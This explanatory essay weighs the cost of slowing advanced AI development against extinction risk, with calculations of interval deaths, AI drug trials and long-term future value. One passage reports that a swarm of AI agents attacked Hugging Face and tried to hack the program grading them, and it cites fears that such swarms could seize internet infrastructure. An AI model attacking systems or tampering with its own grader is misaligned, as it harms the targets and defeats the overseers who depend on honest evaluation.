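# Temporary delay and permanent loss in deciding how fast to develop AI

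## What is the difference between a postponed benefit and a lost one?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may bring large benefits, especially new medicines, but some of the people who build it think it could also lead to human extinction. People who take both possibilities seriously disagree about how fast companies and governments should develop it. A common argument for going slower is that a delay only postpones the benefits, while extinction would mean losing them forever. Critics answer that people who die during the delay also lose the benefits forever, and that the delay may never end.

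Suppose AI-assisted research would produce a cure for a fatal disease in 2030, but slower AI development delays it until 2032. One million people have the disease in 2030, and one patient in ten dies of it each year. Ignoring new cases and other causes of death, 100,000 patients die in the first year of the delay and 90,000 in the second. The remaining 810,000 get the cure in 2032. But if humanity dies out in 2031, none of the million patients get the cure, nor does anyone who would have fallen ill in 2040 or 2400.

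The 810,000 survivors still get the cure, only later, so for them it is a postponed benefit. The 190,000 who die first lose it permanently. Theirs are interval deaths, which AI would have prevented had there been no slowdown. That loss falls on particular people while the rest of the world carries on, whereas extinction makes the cure a permanent loss for everybody.

Part of a delayed benefit is lost unless the benefit lasts as long as it would have without the delay. Patients who survive a two-year delay in a cure spend two more years ill, and their lives do not get longer to make up for it. Someone who would have had twenty healthy years after the cure gets eighteen.

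The one-in-ten chance of dying in a given year is a hazard, which means the chance per year of some event. If the hazard h stays constant, the share of people who survive a delay of D years is (1 − h)^D, which for two years is 0.9² = 0.81. The same calculation applies to humanity as a whole. If war, pandemics and other dangers unrelated to AI carried an extinction hazard of 0.1% a year (an illustrative figure), there would be about a 0.2% chance that humanity died out during the two years and the cure reached nobody. So a delay also adds a small risk that everyone loses the benefit permanently, and that risk grows with the length of the delay.

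An existential catastrophe is human extinction or any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's potential. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described it as an outcome that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world that gave up advanced technology for good might fit the second half of his definition even if nobody died. The catastrophe risk, or p, is the probability that launching advanced AI causes an existential catastrophe.

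### Whose losses count

How much worse extinction is than 190,000 deaths depends on whose lives count. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) distinguishes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people already alive, from an impersonal view, which also counts the lives of all possible future people. In 2003, Bostrom had defined the person-affecting view slightly more broadly, to include people who will come to exist. But he noted that almost any choice with large effects on the future also changes which people are born, so in practice even the broader view leaves future people out.

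On the person-affecting view, extinction in 2031 would deprive some eight billion people of the rest of their lives. A patient who would have lived in 2400 loses nothing, since she never exists. Extinction and deaths during a delay are then the same kind of loss in different quantities, and we can trade one against the other. On the impersonal view, the patient of 2400 counts, along with everyone else who would have lived in the future, so extinction is a far greater loss than the deaths during a delay.

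### What a slowdown slows

A slowdown (or delay) is any policy or choice that makes advanced AI arrive D years later than it otherwise would. D can be much shorter than the pause a company announces. Late in 2026, the AI company Anthropic postponed a large training run by six weeks while the rest of its research continued. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the delay (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

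It also matters which activity slows. Frontier development, the building of models more capable than any that exist, can slow without limiting the use of existing ones. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini exactly as they do now. Existing AI could also be used much more widely. A columnist in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* observes that AI is settling famous problems in mathematics while his bank still has no chatbot that can sort out a funds transfer. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) cites an estimate that the leading developers spend less than 40% of their computing power on running their systems for users, and proposes that they commit to at least 75%, with curing cancer as a national goal.

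Interval deaths count against a frontier slowdown only if a more capable model would have prevented them and existing models could not. If the models of 2026 are capable of producing the 2030 cure, the slowdown need not delay it, and moving computing power from training to medical research might bring it forward. If the cure needs superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field), patients wait the full two years. Nobody knows how the benefits divide between these cases. The claim by 80,000 Hours that today's models alone could transform medicine is a forecast, and slow adoption of AI at banks is weak evidence about laboratories.

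Delaying the use of existing AI is usually worse than delaying the development of new models. A rule that kept current diagnostic systems out of hospitals could lead to deaths right away, and it would do little to reduce the danger from models that do not exist yet.

### The asymmetry argument

The case for caution has a simple skeleton, the asymmetry argument:

1. A slowdown postpones the benefits of advanced AI; it does not cancel them.
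2. The length of the slowdown limits its cost.
3. Extinction is irreversible, and ends the benefits for everyone.
4. A slowdown lowers the catastrophe risk.
5. So a slowdown is worth its cost.

Both sides of today's argument already appeared in a 2003 paper by Bostrom about the settlement of space and the technology it would need. He argued that galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect lasts years or decades, so the risk of never settling space outweighs the loss from settling it late. He drew this conclusion for utilitarians who count all future lives. He added that a utilitarian with a person-affecting view would have to weigh the risk of a species-ending catastrophe against the risk that people now alive die of old age first.

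As it stands, step 5 does not follow, because a long slowdown that barely reduced the risk could satisfy all four premises and still do more harm than good. The argument also needs the reduction in catastrophe risk, multiplied by the loss a catastrophe would cause, to exceed the loss from the delay. In the example of the cure, suppose we count only the lives of the eight billion people now alive. The delay leads to 190,000 deaths, so it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 190,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000, or roughly one in 42,000, which looks easy to achieve.

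But counting only one disease makes the slowdown look easier to justify. Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, so the example's entire two-year toll is little more than one day's deaths. If advanced AI would prevent most deaths from all causes, the bar for justifying the slowdown rises several hundredfold.

Premise 1 assumes that the slowdown ends, so it is doubtful if a delay could become impossible to undo. Such a delay would be a case of lock-in, a state of affairs that is very hard or impossible to leave. Premise 2 may be true but misleading, because the harm from a delay could be limited and still be enormous. That harm may also extend beyond the deaths that occur during the delay.

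Hardly anyone denies premise 3, but people disagree about how much weight to give the irreversible loss. The answer depends on whether all future people count or only those alive today, on how much later benefits are discounted (given less weight), and on how quickly the value of additional years or wealth declines. Premise 4 is the most empirical premise. It depends on how much waiting improves safety, and on what can go wrong or become unattainable in the meantime.

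### Who argues for caution and who for speed

Some people still defend the asymmetry argument in nearly its bare form. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, posted in November 2026, the AI risk researcher Katja Grace calls the stakes of overregulating AI "minuscule" compared with the stakes of underregulating it. She also thinks a stop is unlikely to last extremely long, and compares people who fear that it would to a person on fire who refuses help because he might never manage to get warm again. This comparison depends on premise 1, so it persuades only someone who already believes that restarting is easy.

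The most prominent recent call for a slowdown came from inside the industry. In June 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic was asking only that the world have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. By September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for an actual slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) takes the harm of delay seriously. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable just a few years later. His father's death is an example of an interval death, although no policy had caused the wait.

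Amodei had changed his mind for two reasons. The first was that recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build the next generation of AI, had drastically sped up progress since about the summer, he says. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

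He proposes three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. His version of pacing would allow "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, without halting training. He believes this could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend.

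So his case rests on premise 4 and on timing. He writes that a pause made little sense when people called for one in 2023, because the models of the day were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach a great deal. This is a better argument than the asymmetry alone, since it explains why the extra time would be useful. Still, "greatly" doesn't specify how much, and on his own forecast of cures, a delay of a year or two would be a serious sacrifice.

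Alberto recounts in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed the proposal, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. Trump later brought the companies to the White House, where, according to Townhall, they agreed to admit outside evaluators.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he thinks safe development is possible. He still wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". He suggests several measures for legislation, including a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help to improve its successors. Lifland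 estimates that if such a rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide distributions.

Lifland wants a much longer slowdown. He thinks "many years of slowdown" are necessary before the risk becomes very small, and since the United States does not lead China by nearly that much, the two countries would probably need an agreement. The mathematician Olle Häggström wants development to stop. He had compared Amodei's first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 50. After the sequel, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 to 85 because the slowdown Amodei proposed was much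 smaller than he had assumed.

People who all favour caution thus differ on D by a factor of ten or more. The asymmetry argument cannot settle their disagreement, because it does not estimate how fast the risk falls with time, and each year they add to the delay means more deaths in the interval.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made an early and blunt case for speed in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives," he wrote, and he called the deaths that the missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder". He was right that a postponed cure does not help those who die waiting for it. But calling their deaths murder is a much stronger claim, since by that standard a government that spends less than it could on cancer research also commits murder. He also does not estimate the number of deaths, and the causes he names include car crashes,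 some of which existing or specialised systems might prevent without advances in frontier AI.

Fortune (2023) raised two objections to the manifesto. It questioned whether anyone was seriously asking to slow AI in science and medicine, and it pointed out that AI might also end lives. The first objection is somewhat weaker now that the proposals concern general-purpose models, which medical research may come to depend on. The second still applies, because in that passage the manifesto counts the deaths from going slowly but leaves out any from going fast.

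Bostrom's 2026 paper does count both, and likens launching superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In the LessWrong post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) instead disputes premise 1, arguing that progress now depends on massive investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably turn into an AI winter, a long collapse of funding and interest. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. If wolajacy is right, what Grace and Amodei treat as a delay could itself be a permanent loss.

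## Is the cost of a delay limited to the deaths that occur during it?

Premise 2 of the asymmetry argument is that the length of a slowdown limits its cost. The natural way to test this is to count deaths. About 63 million people died in 2025, according to Our World in Data. That figure is a projection, because the United Nations estimates behind the site's *Death rate* (2024) end in 2023 and the next update is due in July 2027. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *The top 10 causes of death* (2026) gives a total of 61 million for 2023. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, which is close enough to both totals to use here.

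Ischaemic heart disease, in which too little blood reaches the heart, killed 9.5 million people in 2023. Stroke killed 6.8 million, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease 3.6 million, lower respiratory infections such as pneumonia 2.7 million, and Alzheimer's disease and other dementias 2.1 million. Diabetes and lung cancer come next, with about two million each. In low-income countries, by contrast, seven of the ten leading causes of death are communicable diseases, which still include malaria, tuberculosis and HIV.

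### How the deaths add up

Suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent 40% of all deaths, or about 25 million a year. This is a generous assumption, since the five biggest causes of death together kill about that many people. The full effect would take time, because scientists have to discover treatments, test them and get them to patients. Let a(t) be the number of deaths AI prevents per year, t years after the date it would arrive without a slowdown. This number starts near zero and rises to a plateau, A.

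A slowdown of D years moves the whole curve D years later, so that in year t AI prevents a(t − D) deaths instead of a(t). To find the number of deaths due to the slowdown by some later year T, we add up the difference:

∫₀ᵀ [a(t) − a(t − D)] dt = (area under a between T − D and T) = A × D

The first step holds because the delayed world follows the same curve D years later, so by year T it has missed only the last D years of the undelayed world's curve. The second step holds once T is late enough for those D years to lie on the plateau, where AI prevents A deaths every year, so the shape of the rise doesn't affect the total.

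With A at 24.8 million a year and D at two years, the slowdown leads to 49.6 million more deaths, roughly 260 times the toll in the earlier example of a single delayed cure. The shape of the rise does affect when people die, as the next table shows for treatments that reach their full effect at once, or steadily over ten or thirty years.

| Time until AI has its full effect | Deaths during the two-year delay | Deaths within ten years of the original arrival date | Deaths in the end |
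|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.6 million | 49.6 million | 49.6 million |
| 10 years | 5.0 million | 44.6 million | 49.6 million |
| 30 years | 1.7 million | 14.9 million | 49.6 million |

If treatments take ten years to spread, nine in ten of the deaths caused by a two-year delay happen after it ends. They are still interval deaths, because the people who die would have had the treatment by then without the delay. Counting only the deaths during the delay would underestimate the total tenfold. But multiplying all 62 million yearly deaths by two would overestimate it, unless AI would eventually prevent every death.

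So premise 2 is right that the number of lives lost is proportional to the length of the delay. In this example, each day of delay leads to about 68,000 deaths. Anthropic's six-week postponement, which Lifland estimates is equivalent to two to three days of real delay, would lead to between 136,000 and 204,000 deaths if medical progress were also delayed by two to three days. Amodei's "extra year or two" would lead to 25 to 50 million. These numbers depend heavily on A, which nobody knows. If advanced AI would prevent only 5% of deaths, a two-year slowdown would lead to about six million. The numbers also depend on the world's yearly death toll while the new treatments are spreading, which changes as populations grow and age.

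### Life-years, illness and income

A man whom AI saves from a heart attack will later die of something else, so in the long run the world's yearly death toll may hardly fall. For the calculation to make sense, a(t) must be the number of people whose deaths AI postpones in a given year. The 50 million are then people who die sooner than they would have without the delay, and it matters how much sooner they die.

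If each person who dies because of the two-year slowdown would otherwise have gained ten years, about 500 million years of life are lost, or about three weeks for each of the eight billion people now alive. If AI could also reverse ageing and each of them would have gained 500 years, the loss is 25 billion years of life, or about three years for everyone alive. (Bostrom assumes a life expectancy of about 1,400 years after a successful launch.) AI that reversed ageing would also prevent far more than 40% of deaths, which would raise A. The loss is still finite and proportional to D, but it is at least fifty times as large. Saying that the loss is limited is therefore not very informative until we know how many years each saved life would gain.

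The same reasoning applies to illness. Amodei says that hundreds of millions of people have a very low quality of life because of addiction, depression, schizophrenia and similar conditions. If AI would lead to effective treatment for 300 million of them, a two-year slowdown would mean 600 million additional years of illness, even if none of these people died of it. Poverty also belongs in the total. Amodei puts income per person at about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States, and two more years at the lower figure are a loss to a family that AI would have made richer. As long as health and income eventually settle at some new level, A × D gives these losses too, with A measured in healthy years or dollars.

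But income may not level off. Suppose world output grows by 2% a year without advanced AI and by 10% a year with it. A two-year delay then leaves output 14% lower in every later year. Ten years after AI would have arrived, that year's shortfall equals 36% of today's world output. After thirty years, it is almost two and a half times today's output. Because output never levels off in this case, the total loss in dollars grows without limit, so premise 2 is false if dollars are what we care about.

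The same example looks much less alarming if we measure the loss in time. The delayed world reaches every level of income about 19 months later, and this lag never increases. The lag is less than 24 months because the economy still grows a little during the delay. After thirty years, people would be 15 times as rich as today instead of 17 times. How bad that is depends on how much extra wealth is worth to people who are already rich. Growth at 10% also cannot last forever if resources are finite, and once output reaches a ceiling, the loss is again limited, though the limit may be very high.

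### When the loss is smaller than A × D

The calculation assumes that the delayed curve has the same shape as the original one, which may not be true. During a slowdown, hospitals could prepare for new treatments, laboratories could automate their experiments, and the AI that arrived later might be better at medicine than the earlier version would have been. Suppose the benefits start two years late but still reach their full level on the original date, ten years out. With a steady rise in both cases, the loss falls from 50 million lives to 25 million. If instead a slowdown scared off the investors who pay for AI, as wolajacy expects, the later rise would be slower and the loss would exceed A × D.

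Catching up halves the loss here only because the slowdown itself makes later progress faster. If governments were going to modernise their hospitals anyway, patients would have benefited from that without a slowdown too, so the modernisation does not reduce the loss from the slowdown.

Existing AI also reduces the loss, as long as people remain free to use it. Suppose today's models and specialised medical systems would eventually prevent 15% of deaths, and more advanced AI would raise this to 40%. A slowdown in frontier development would then delay only the additional 25 percentage points, so a two-year slowdown would result in 31 million preventable deaths instead of 50 million. Supporters of a slowdown can strengthen their case by spreading existing systems faster, but the lives this saves count in favour of the slowdown only if they would have been lost without the slowdown.

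### Would advanced AI make medicine much faster?

In the best-known optimistic forecast, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei predicts that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He observes that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Most are new tools, such as CRISPR gene editing. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, and often much later than they could have. Biologists had known since the 1980s that bacteria have CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes in general.

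Amodei infers that these discoveries depend mainly on talent, and that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often. Many do not depend on one another, so AI systems could work on hundreds at once. He is very sceptical that a century of progress could happen in one year, because cells take time to grow and some experiments must wait for the results of others.

He is also not very worried about how slow clinical trials are. He argues that much of the slowness comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, so researchers need a huge study to detect the benefit. The mRNA vaccines for COVID worked extremely well, and regulators approved them in nine months. He thinks treatments that effective could realistically take about a year each.

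Teslo replied to Amodei in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* in 2026, after he had repeated the one-year figure in an interview. She has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to reform clinical trials. She objects that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Only about one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, and AI may well improve that. But researchers still have to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait long enough to see how the drug affects people.

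Her best example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Experiments on rats predict unusually well which drugs will work in people, so 83.7% of Phase III trials (the large trials that usually come last before approval) succeed, compared with an average of about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, researchers have to wait until enough patients break a bone. They typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and spend $500 million to $1 billion.

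This is good evidence that reliable drugs alone do not make trials quick or attract investment. It is weaker evidence about the kind of drug Amodei has in mind, because a pill that prevented nearly all fractures would show its effect in a much smaller trial than one that prevented a third of them. But even a small trial has to run until the effect can appear. No one can find out in a year whether a treatment prevents dementia over the next twenty, and Teslo calls ageing the most extreme case, since an effect on lifespan could take decades to show. Eight of the ten leading causes of death are noncommunicable diseases, many of which develop over years, so trials are likely to be slow for many of the diseases that kill the most people.

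Researchers can shorten the wait with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that predict the outcome patients care about. For osteoporosis, bone density could stand in for fractures. AI might help find such measurements, but the effort to qualify bone density for use in trials took twelve years. Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process. She would also like the United States to copy Australia, where most early trials need approval from an ethics committee but sponsors only have to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites start giving patients drugs about twice as fast. Neither qualifying surrogate endpoints faster nor adopting Australia's rules requires more advanced AI.

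Slow trials usually do not reduce the loss from a slowdown in AI. If AI designs a drug and seven years of trials follow, a two-year slowdown postpones both the design and the approval by two years, so patients wait nine years instead of seven. The loss is still A × D, though it starts later.

Slow trials reduce the harm of a slowdown if promising drugs are already waiting to be tested, because more designs would only lengthen the queue. Better designs could still help. If the system can test 100 drugs a year and one in ten succeeds, patients get ten new drugs a year. If AI raises the success rate to one in five, they get twenty from the same number of trials.

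Delivery is a different kind of bottleneck, because it can lower A itself. Malaria, tuberculosis and HIV still kill many people in poor countries, although doctors know how to treat them. HIV deaths fell by 62% worldwide between 2000 and 2023, largely because treatment reached more people. Amodei points out that medicines usually get used once they are developed, but he is less confident that AI can overcome poverty and corruption than that it can invent cures. Even drugs designed by a superintelligence would not save people who cannot get to a clinic, so A may be well below what the new treatments could achieve if everyone had them.

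### What have AI-designed drugs achieved so far?

Drugs already designed with AI offer some evidence about timing. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) lists none with full approval from the FDA, the American drug regulator, as of October 2026. The most informative case is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with a high death rate. AI identified the protein to target and designed the molecule. Getting from the protein to a candidate drug took roughly 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (2024).

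*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the drug's Phase IIa trial, a small early test in patients. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, 71 patients in China took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, alongside their usual medicines. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, rose by an average of 98.4 ml in patients who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20.3 ml in those on the placebo.

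That result is less impressive than it sounds because each group had only about 18 people. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports overlapping 95% confidence intervals (10.9 to 185.9 ml for the drug and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for the placebo) and largely inconclusive results on quality of life. The trial justifies little beyond running a larger one.

The larger trial began in September 2026. It will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese sites for 52 weeks each and should finish at the end of 2029, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years from the start of this phase "under favorable conditions". The main measure is the decline in lung capacity, so even a clear success would not directly show that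 patients live longer.

Insilico Medicine has also claimed that six "ageing clocks", which estimate biological age from proteins, gave younger readings for patients on rentosertib. The claim, made in the company release *Insilico's AI-Driven IPF Candidate Rentosertib Shows Potential for Biological Age Reversal* (2026), is based on data from 42 patients over 12 weeks. It would take a far longer study to find out whether the drug slows ageing.

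Another drug, zasocitinib, is closer to approval. Takeda tested it on nearly 3,000 people with psoriasis, a skin disease, and about 70% had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks. The FDA should decide in early 2027. But psoriasis is not a leading cause of death. The company Nimbus discovered the drug in 2020 using physics-based simulation as well as machine learning, and its head of research objects to calling it the first approved AI drug. Some AI drugs have failed, including one for the nerve disease ALS that did not get beyond an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

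The success rates of AI-discovered drugs are still hard to interpret. A 2024 analysis cited by City News Service found that 80 to 90% of them passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug seems to work, 40% succeeded, and the researchers saw no advantage over ordinary drugs. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports a Phase II rate of 45% for AI-focused companies against 29% for the whole industry. The AI figures are similar, so the two sources differ mostly on how well other drugs do. Ren Feng, Insilico's co-chief executive, has an incentive to claim an advantage, but he told City News Service that AI-developed drugs have not shown a higher success rate, because too few have finished late-stage trials.

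All these drugs came from earlier, mostly specialised systems. A slowdown in frontier development would not stop the drugs' trials, and we cannot judge from the results how good a far more capable AI's designs would be. The Nobel-winning chemist Michael Levitt doubts that better designs would be enough, because researchers have good computer models of atoms and proteins but not of patients. Teslo thinks AI could predict patients' responses only after learning from much more human data, which has to come from trials.

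The drug rentosertib shows how long testing can take after a quick discovery. It had been through Phase I by 2024 and is unlikely to be approved before about 2030, so its trials will have taken at least six years. If powerful AI arrived in 2027 and its drugs needed as long, few patients would benefit before 2033. A two-year slowdown beginning in 2027 would then cause hardly any deaths while it lasted and almost all of its deaths in the 2030s and later. A government that reviewed the policy in 2029 would see no rise in mortality to indicate those later deaths.

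## How do delay and extinction compare if all future people count?

Mortality statistics would leave out some of the people a slowdown affects, because they would never be born. If advanced AI would help humanity grow and settle other star systems, each year of delay postpones those larger societies. On the impersonal view, the lives that would have been lived in them during that year are a loss, and Bostrom estimated their number in 2003.

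Bostrom put the number of stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, at 10¹³, or ten trillion. If ten billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. Assuming that a life lasts about a century, a century's delay would prevent 10²³ lives, or over 10¹³ per second. His higher estimate assumes that minds could run on computers. The resources of one star might power 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁷ or fewer. Each star could then support 10²⁵ minds, and each second of delay would prevent about 10²⁹ lives.

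Bostrom put safety ahead of speed, even though the lower estimate of the loss is more than a thousand times the present population of the Earth for every second of delay. A loss that large seems an overwhelming reason for speed, since bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than nearly anything else a philanthropist could attempt.

### Why one percentage point of risk outweighs ten million years

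Suppose a settled supercluster produces an amount of value v each year and lasts for T years. A delay of D years loses v × D. Lowering the catastrophe risk by Δp gains Δp × v × T on average, because it makes the whole future that much more likely. The gain equals the loss when

D = Δp × T

With T at a billion years and Δp at one percentage point, the break-even delay D is 10 million years. The yearly value v cancels out, so D is the same whether a second's delay means 10¹³ missing lives or 10²⁹. Bostrom's figure of "over 10 million years" is right for two reasons. Galaxies last for several billion years, and a delay loses value only if humanity survives. If p falls from 10% to 9%, for instance, D is about 11 million years even with T at a billion.

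By the same formula, a two-year slowdown is worthwhile if it lowers the catastrophe risk by more than two in a billion. Bostrom concluded that utilitarians could shorten their principle to "Minimize existential risk!" He also wrote that "even the slightest effect" on the chance of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on its date. This slightly exaggerates, since a reduction of one in ten billion would not justify a two-year delay. But the threshold is so low that the value of a slowdown depends almost entirely on whether it raises or lowers the risk overall. If it raised the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, it would do as much harm as a delay of 100,000 years.

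The conclusion depends on assuming that future lives are worth living, that a good life counts equally whenever someone lives it, and that extra people keep adding value even when there are already very many. Bostrom thinks the conclusion still holds if future lives are discounted slightly. He thinks it also holds if extra people add less and less value, as long as some significant part of what matters keeps adding up.

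### Does a delay remove good years or only move them?

Bostrom's arithmetic works if the future ends on a fixed date, so that every year of waiting removes one good year, but the future may not end that way. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord pictures humanity's future as a curve whose height is the value of humanity's existence at each moment. The area under the curve is the total value of the future. Value can mean happiness alone or also include knowledge, art and the natural world, as long as we can add it up over time.

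Suppose a civilisation's remaining five years are worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It stands still for one year and then carries on as it otherwise would have.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | – | 15 |
| Delay, fixed end | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | – | 11 |
| Delay, end moves with progress | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 16 |

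If the sun burns out after year 5 whatever anyone does, the delay reduces the total by 4, because the civilisation spends an extra year at today's level, its lowest, and never has its best year. But if the civilisation ends because of a technology it invents at the height of its progress, the delay postpones the end as well. The civilisation then has every year it would have had without the delay, plus one more at today's level.

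With a fixed end, a delay of D years loses (v_τ − v₀) × D, where v₀ is today's level of value and v_τ is the level just before the end. If the end moves with progress, the delay instead gains v₀ × D. (This would be a loss if the world were bad on balance today, say because of the suffering of farm animals.) The fixed-end loss has the same form as A × D in the medical calculation, with the improvement in value replacing lives saved per year. It does not grow with the length of the future, even though the delay affects every later moment.

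Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (Forethought, 2024) gives examples of endings whose date is fixed and endings that move with progress. The sun, an asteroid or a supervolcano would end humanity on the same date however fast we progressed. Nuclear war, exhausted resources or a slow decline under accumulating bureaucracy would come sooner if progress were faster. Ord does not say which kind of ending is more likely, but complains that people who study progress hardly ever ask. Even an uncertain answer would be useful. Suppose a year at the final level of progress is worth ten times a year at today's. A uniform delay of one year then loses nine years' worth of today's value if the end date is fixed, and gains one year's worth if the end is delayed too. The delay is therefore bad on average if the chance of a fixed end date is above one in ten.

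*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, a reply to Ord, argues for faster progress. It reasons that a civilisation that destroys itself probably never spread far through space and probably governed itself badly, so most of the value at stake lies in futures that end at a fixed time. Faster progress helps in those futures, so the paper concludes that we should act as if ours is one of them. It concedes that self-destruction might be so much more common than a fixed end that it outweighs this argument, and that hurrying could make self-destruction more likely. The second concession is more damaging, because a change in the chance of survival affects the entire future and a change of pace does not.

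Ord compares delay and extinction with an example. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the near future, and some measure raises this to 81%. The expected value of everything afterwards rises by 1.25% (81/80). Suppose also that humanity would otherwise last a million years, which is typical for a species, and spend most of that time near its final level of value. A year's delay then loses at most about one part in a million of that future. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point is therefore worth about 12,500 years of delay.

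Readers who find ten trillion settled stars implausible can leave them out. If people never leave the Earth, 100 million are born each year, and humanity lasts a million years, there will be 10¹⁴ future lives. A two-year slowdown that leads to 50 million earlier deaths is then worthwhile if it lowers the catastrophe risk by more than one in two million, even if we count each death as the loss of a whole life. The trade is still uncomfortable, because nobody could measure so small a change in risk and the people who would die sooner are real. Someone could reasonably take this as evidence that merely possible people should count for less than the impersonal view requires.

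The comparison changes if value keeps growing exponentially until the end. If it grew by 1% every year, a one-year delay would make each later year about 1% worse, and so lose about 1% of the future's total value, however long that future was. To be worthwhile, each year of waiting would have to raise the chance of survival by about 1% (from 90% to 90.9%, for example). Ord doubts that value could grow exponentially for so long. He suggests that, because of physical limits, humanity's resources might instead grow with the cube of time as it spread outwards. A year's delay in a million-year future would then lose four millionths of its value, because the final level would be four times the average.

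As with medical treatments, the loss is smaller if the delayed world catches up. Suppose it makes up a two-year delay within a century, and the value of each year doubles over that time. The loss is then only two years' worth of value at today's level, because everything after that century is the same as it would have been without the delay.

### Slowing AI while everything else continues

Ord's formulas apply to a uniform delay, in which developments in medicine, weapons, politics and AI all happen D years late. Slowing only AI lets the rest continue. If AI is the most likely cause of humanity's end, slowing it postpones the end, and people gain extra years at today's level. If an engineered pandemic is the most likely cause, slowing AI does not postpone the pandemic, but it may postpone a defence against it. Alignment researchers, lawmakers and diplomats can also keep working during an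 AI slowdown, whereas a uniform delay would set back their work too.

Slowing AI alone could therefore be much better or much worse than a uniform delay. Ord thinks that efforts to advance progress can rival efforts to reduce existential risk only through uneven effects of this kind, such as better defences arriving before the dangers they protect against. He also points out that the value of some improvements, like the value of survival, grows in proportion to the whole future. If humanity's values will become fixed at some point, improving them beforehand could make every later year better. The benefit of using a delay to improve those values would easily exceed the loss from waiting, but a delay that made them worse would be correspondingly harmful.

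### Galaxies that move out of reach

Waiting causes some physical losses that no later effort can recover. Space is expanding at an increasing rate, so distant galaxies keep passing beyond the reach of anything that leaves here, even at the speed of light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the current limit at 16.5 billion light years, and about 20 billion galaxies lie within it. Each year the limit shrinks by about one light year and roughly three galaxies pass out of reach, which amounts to thousands of stars every second.

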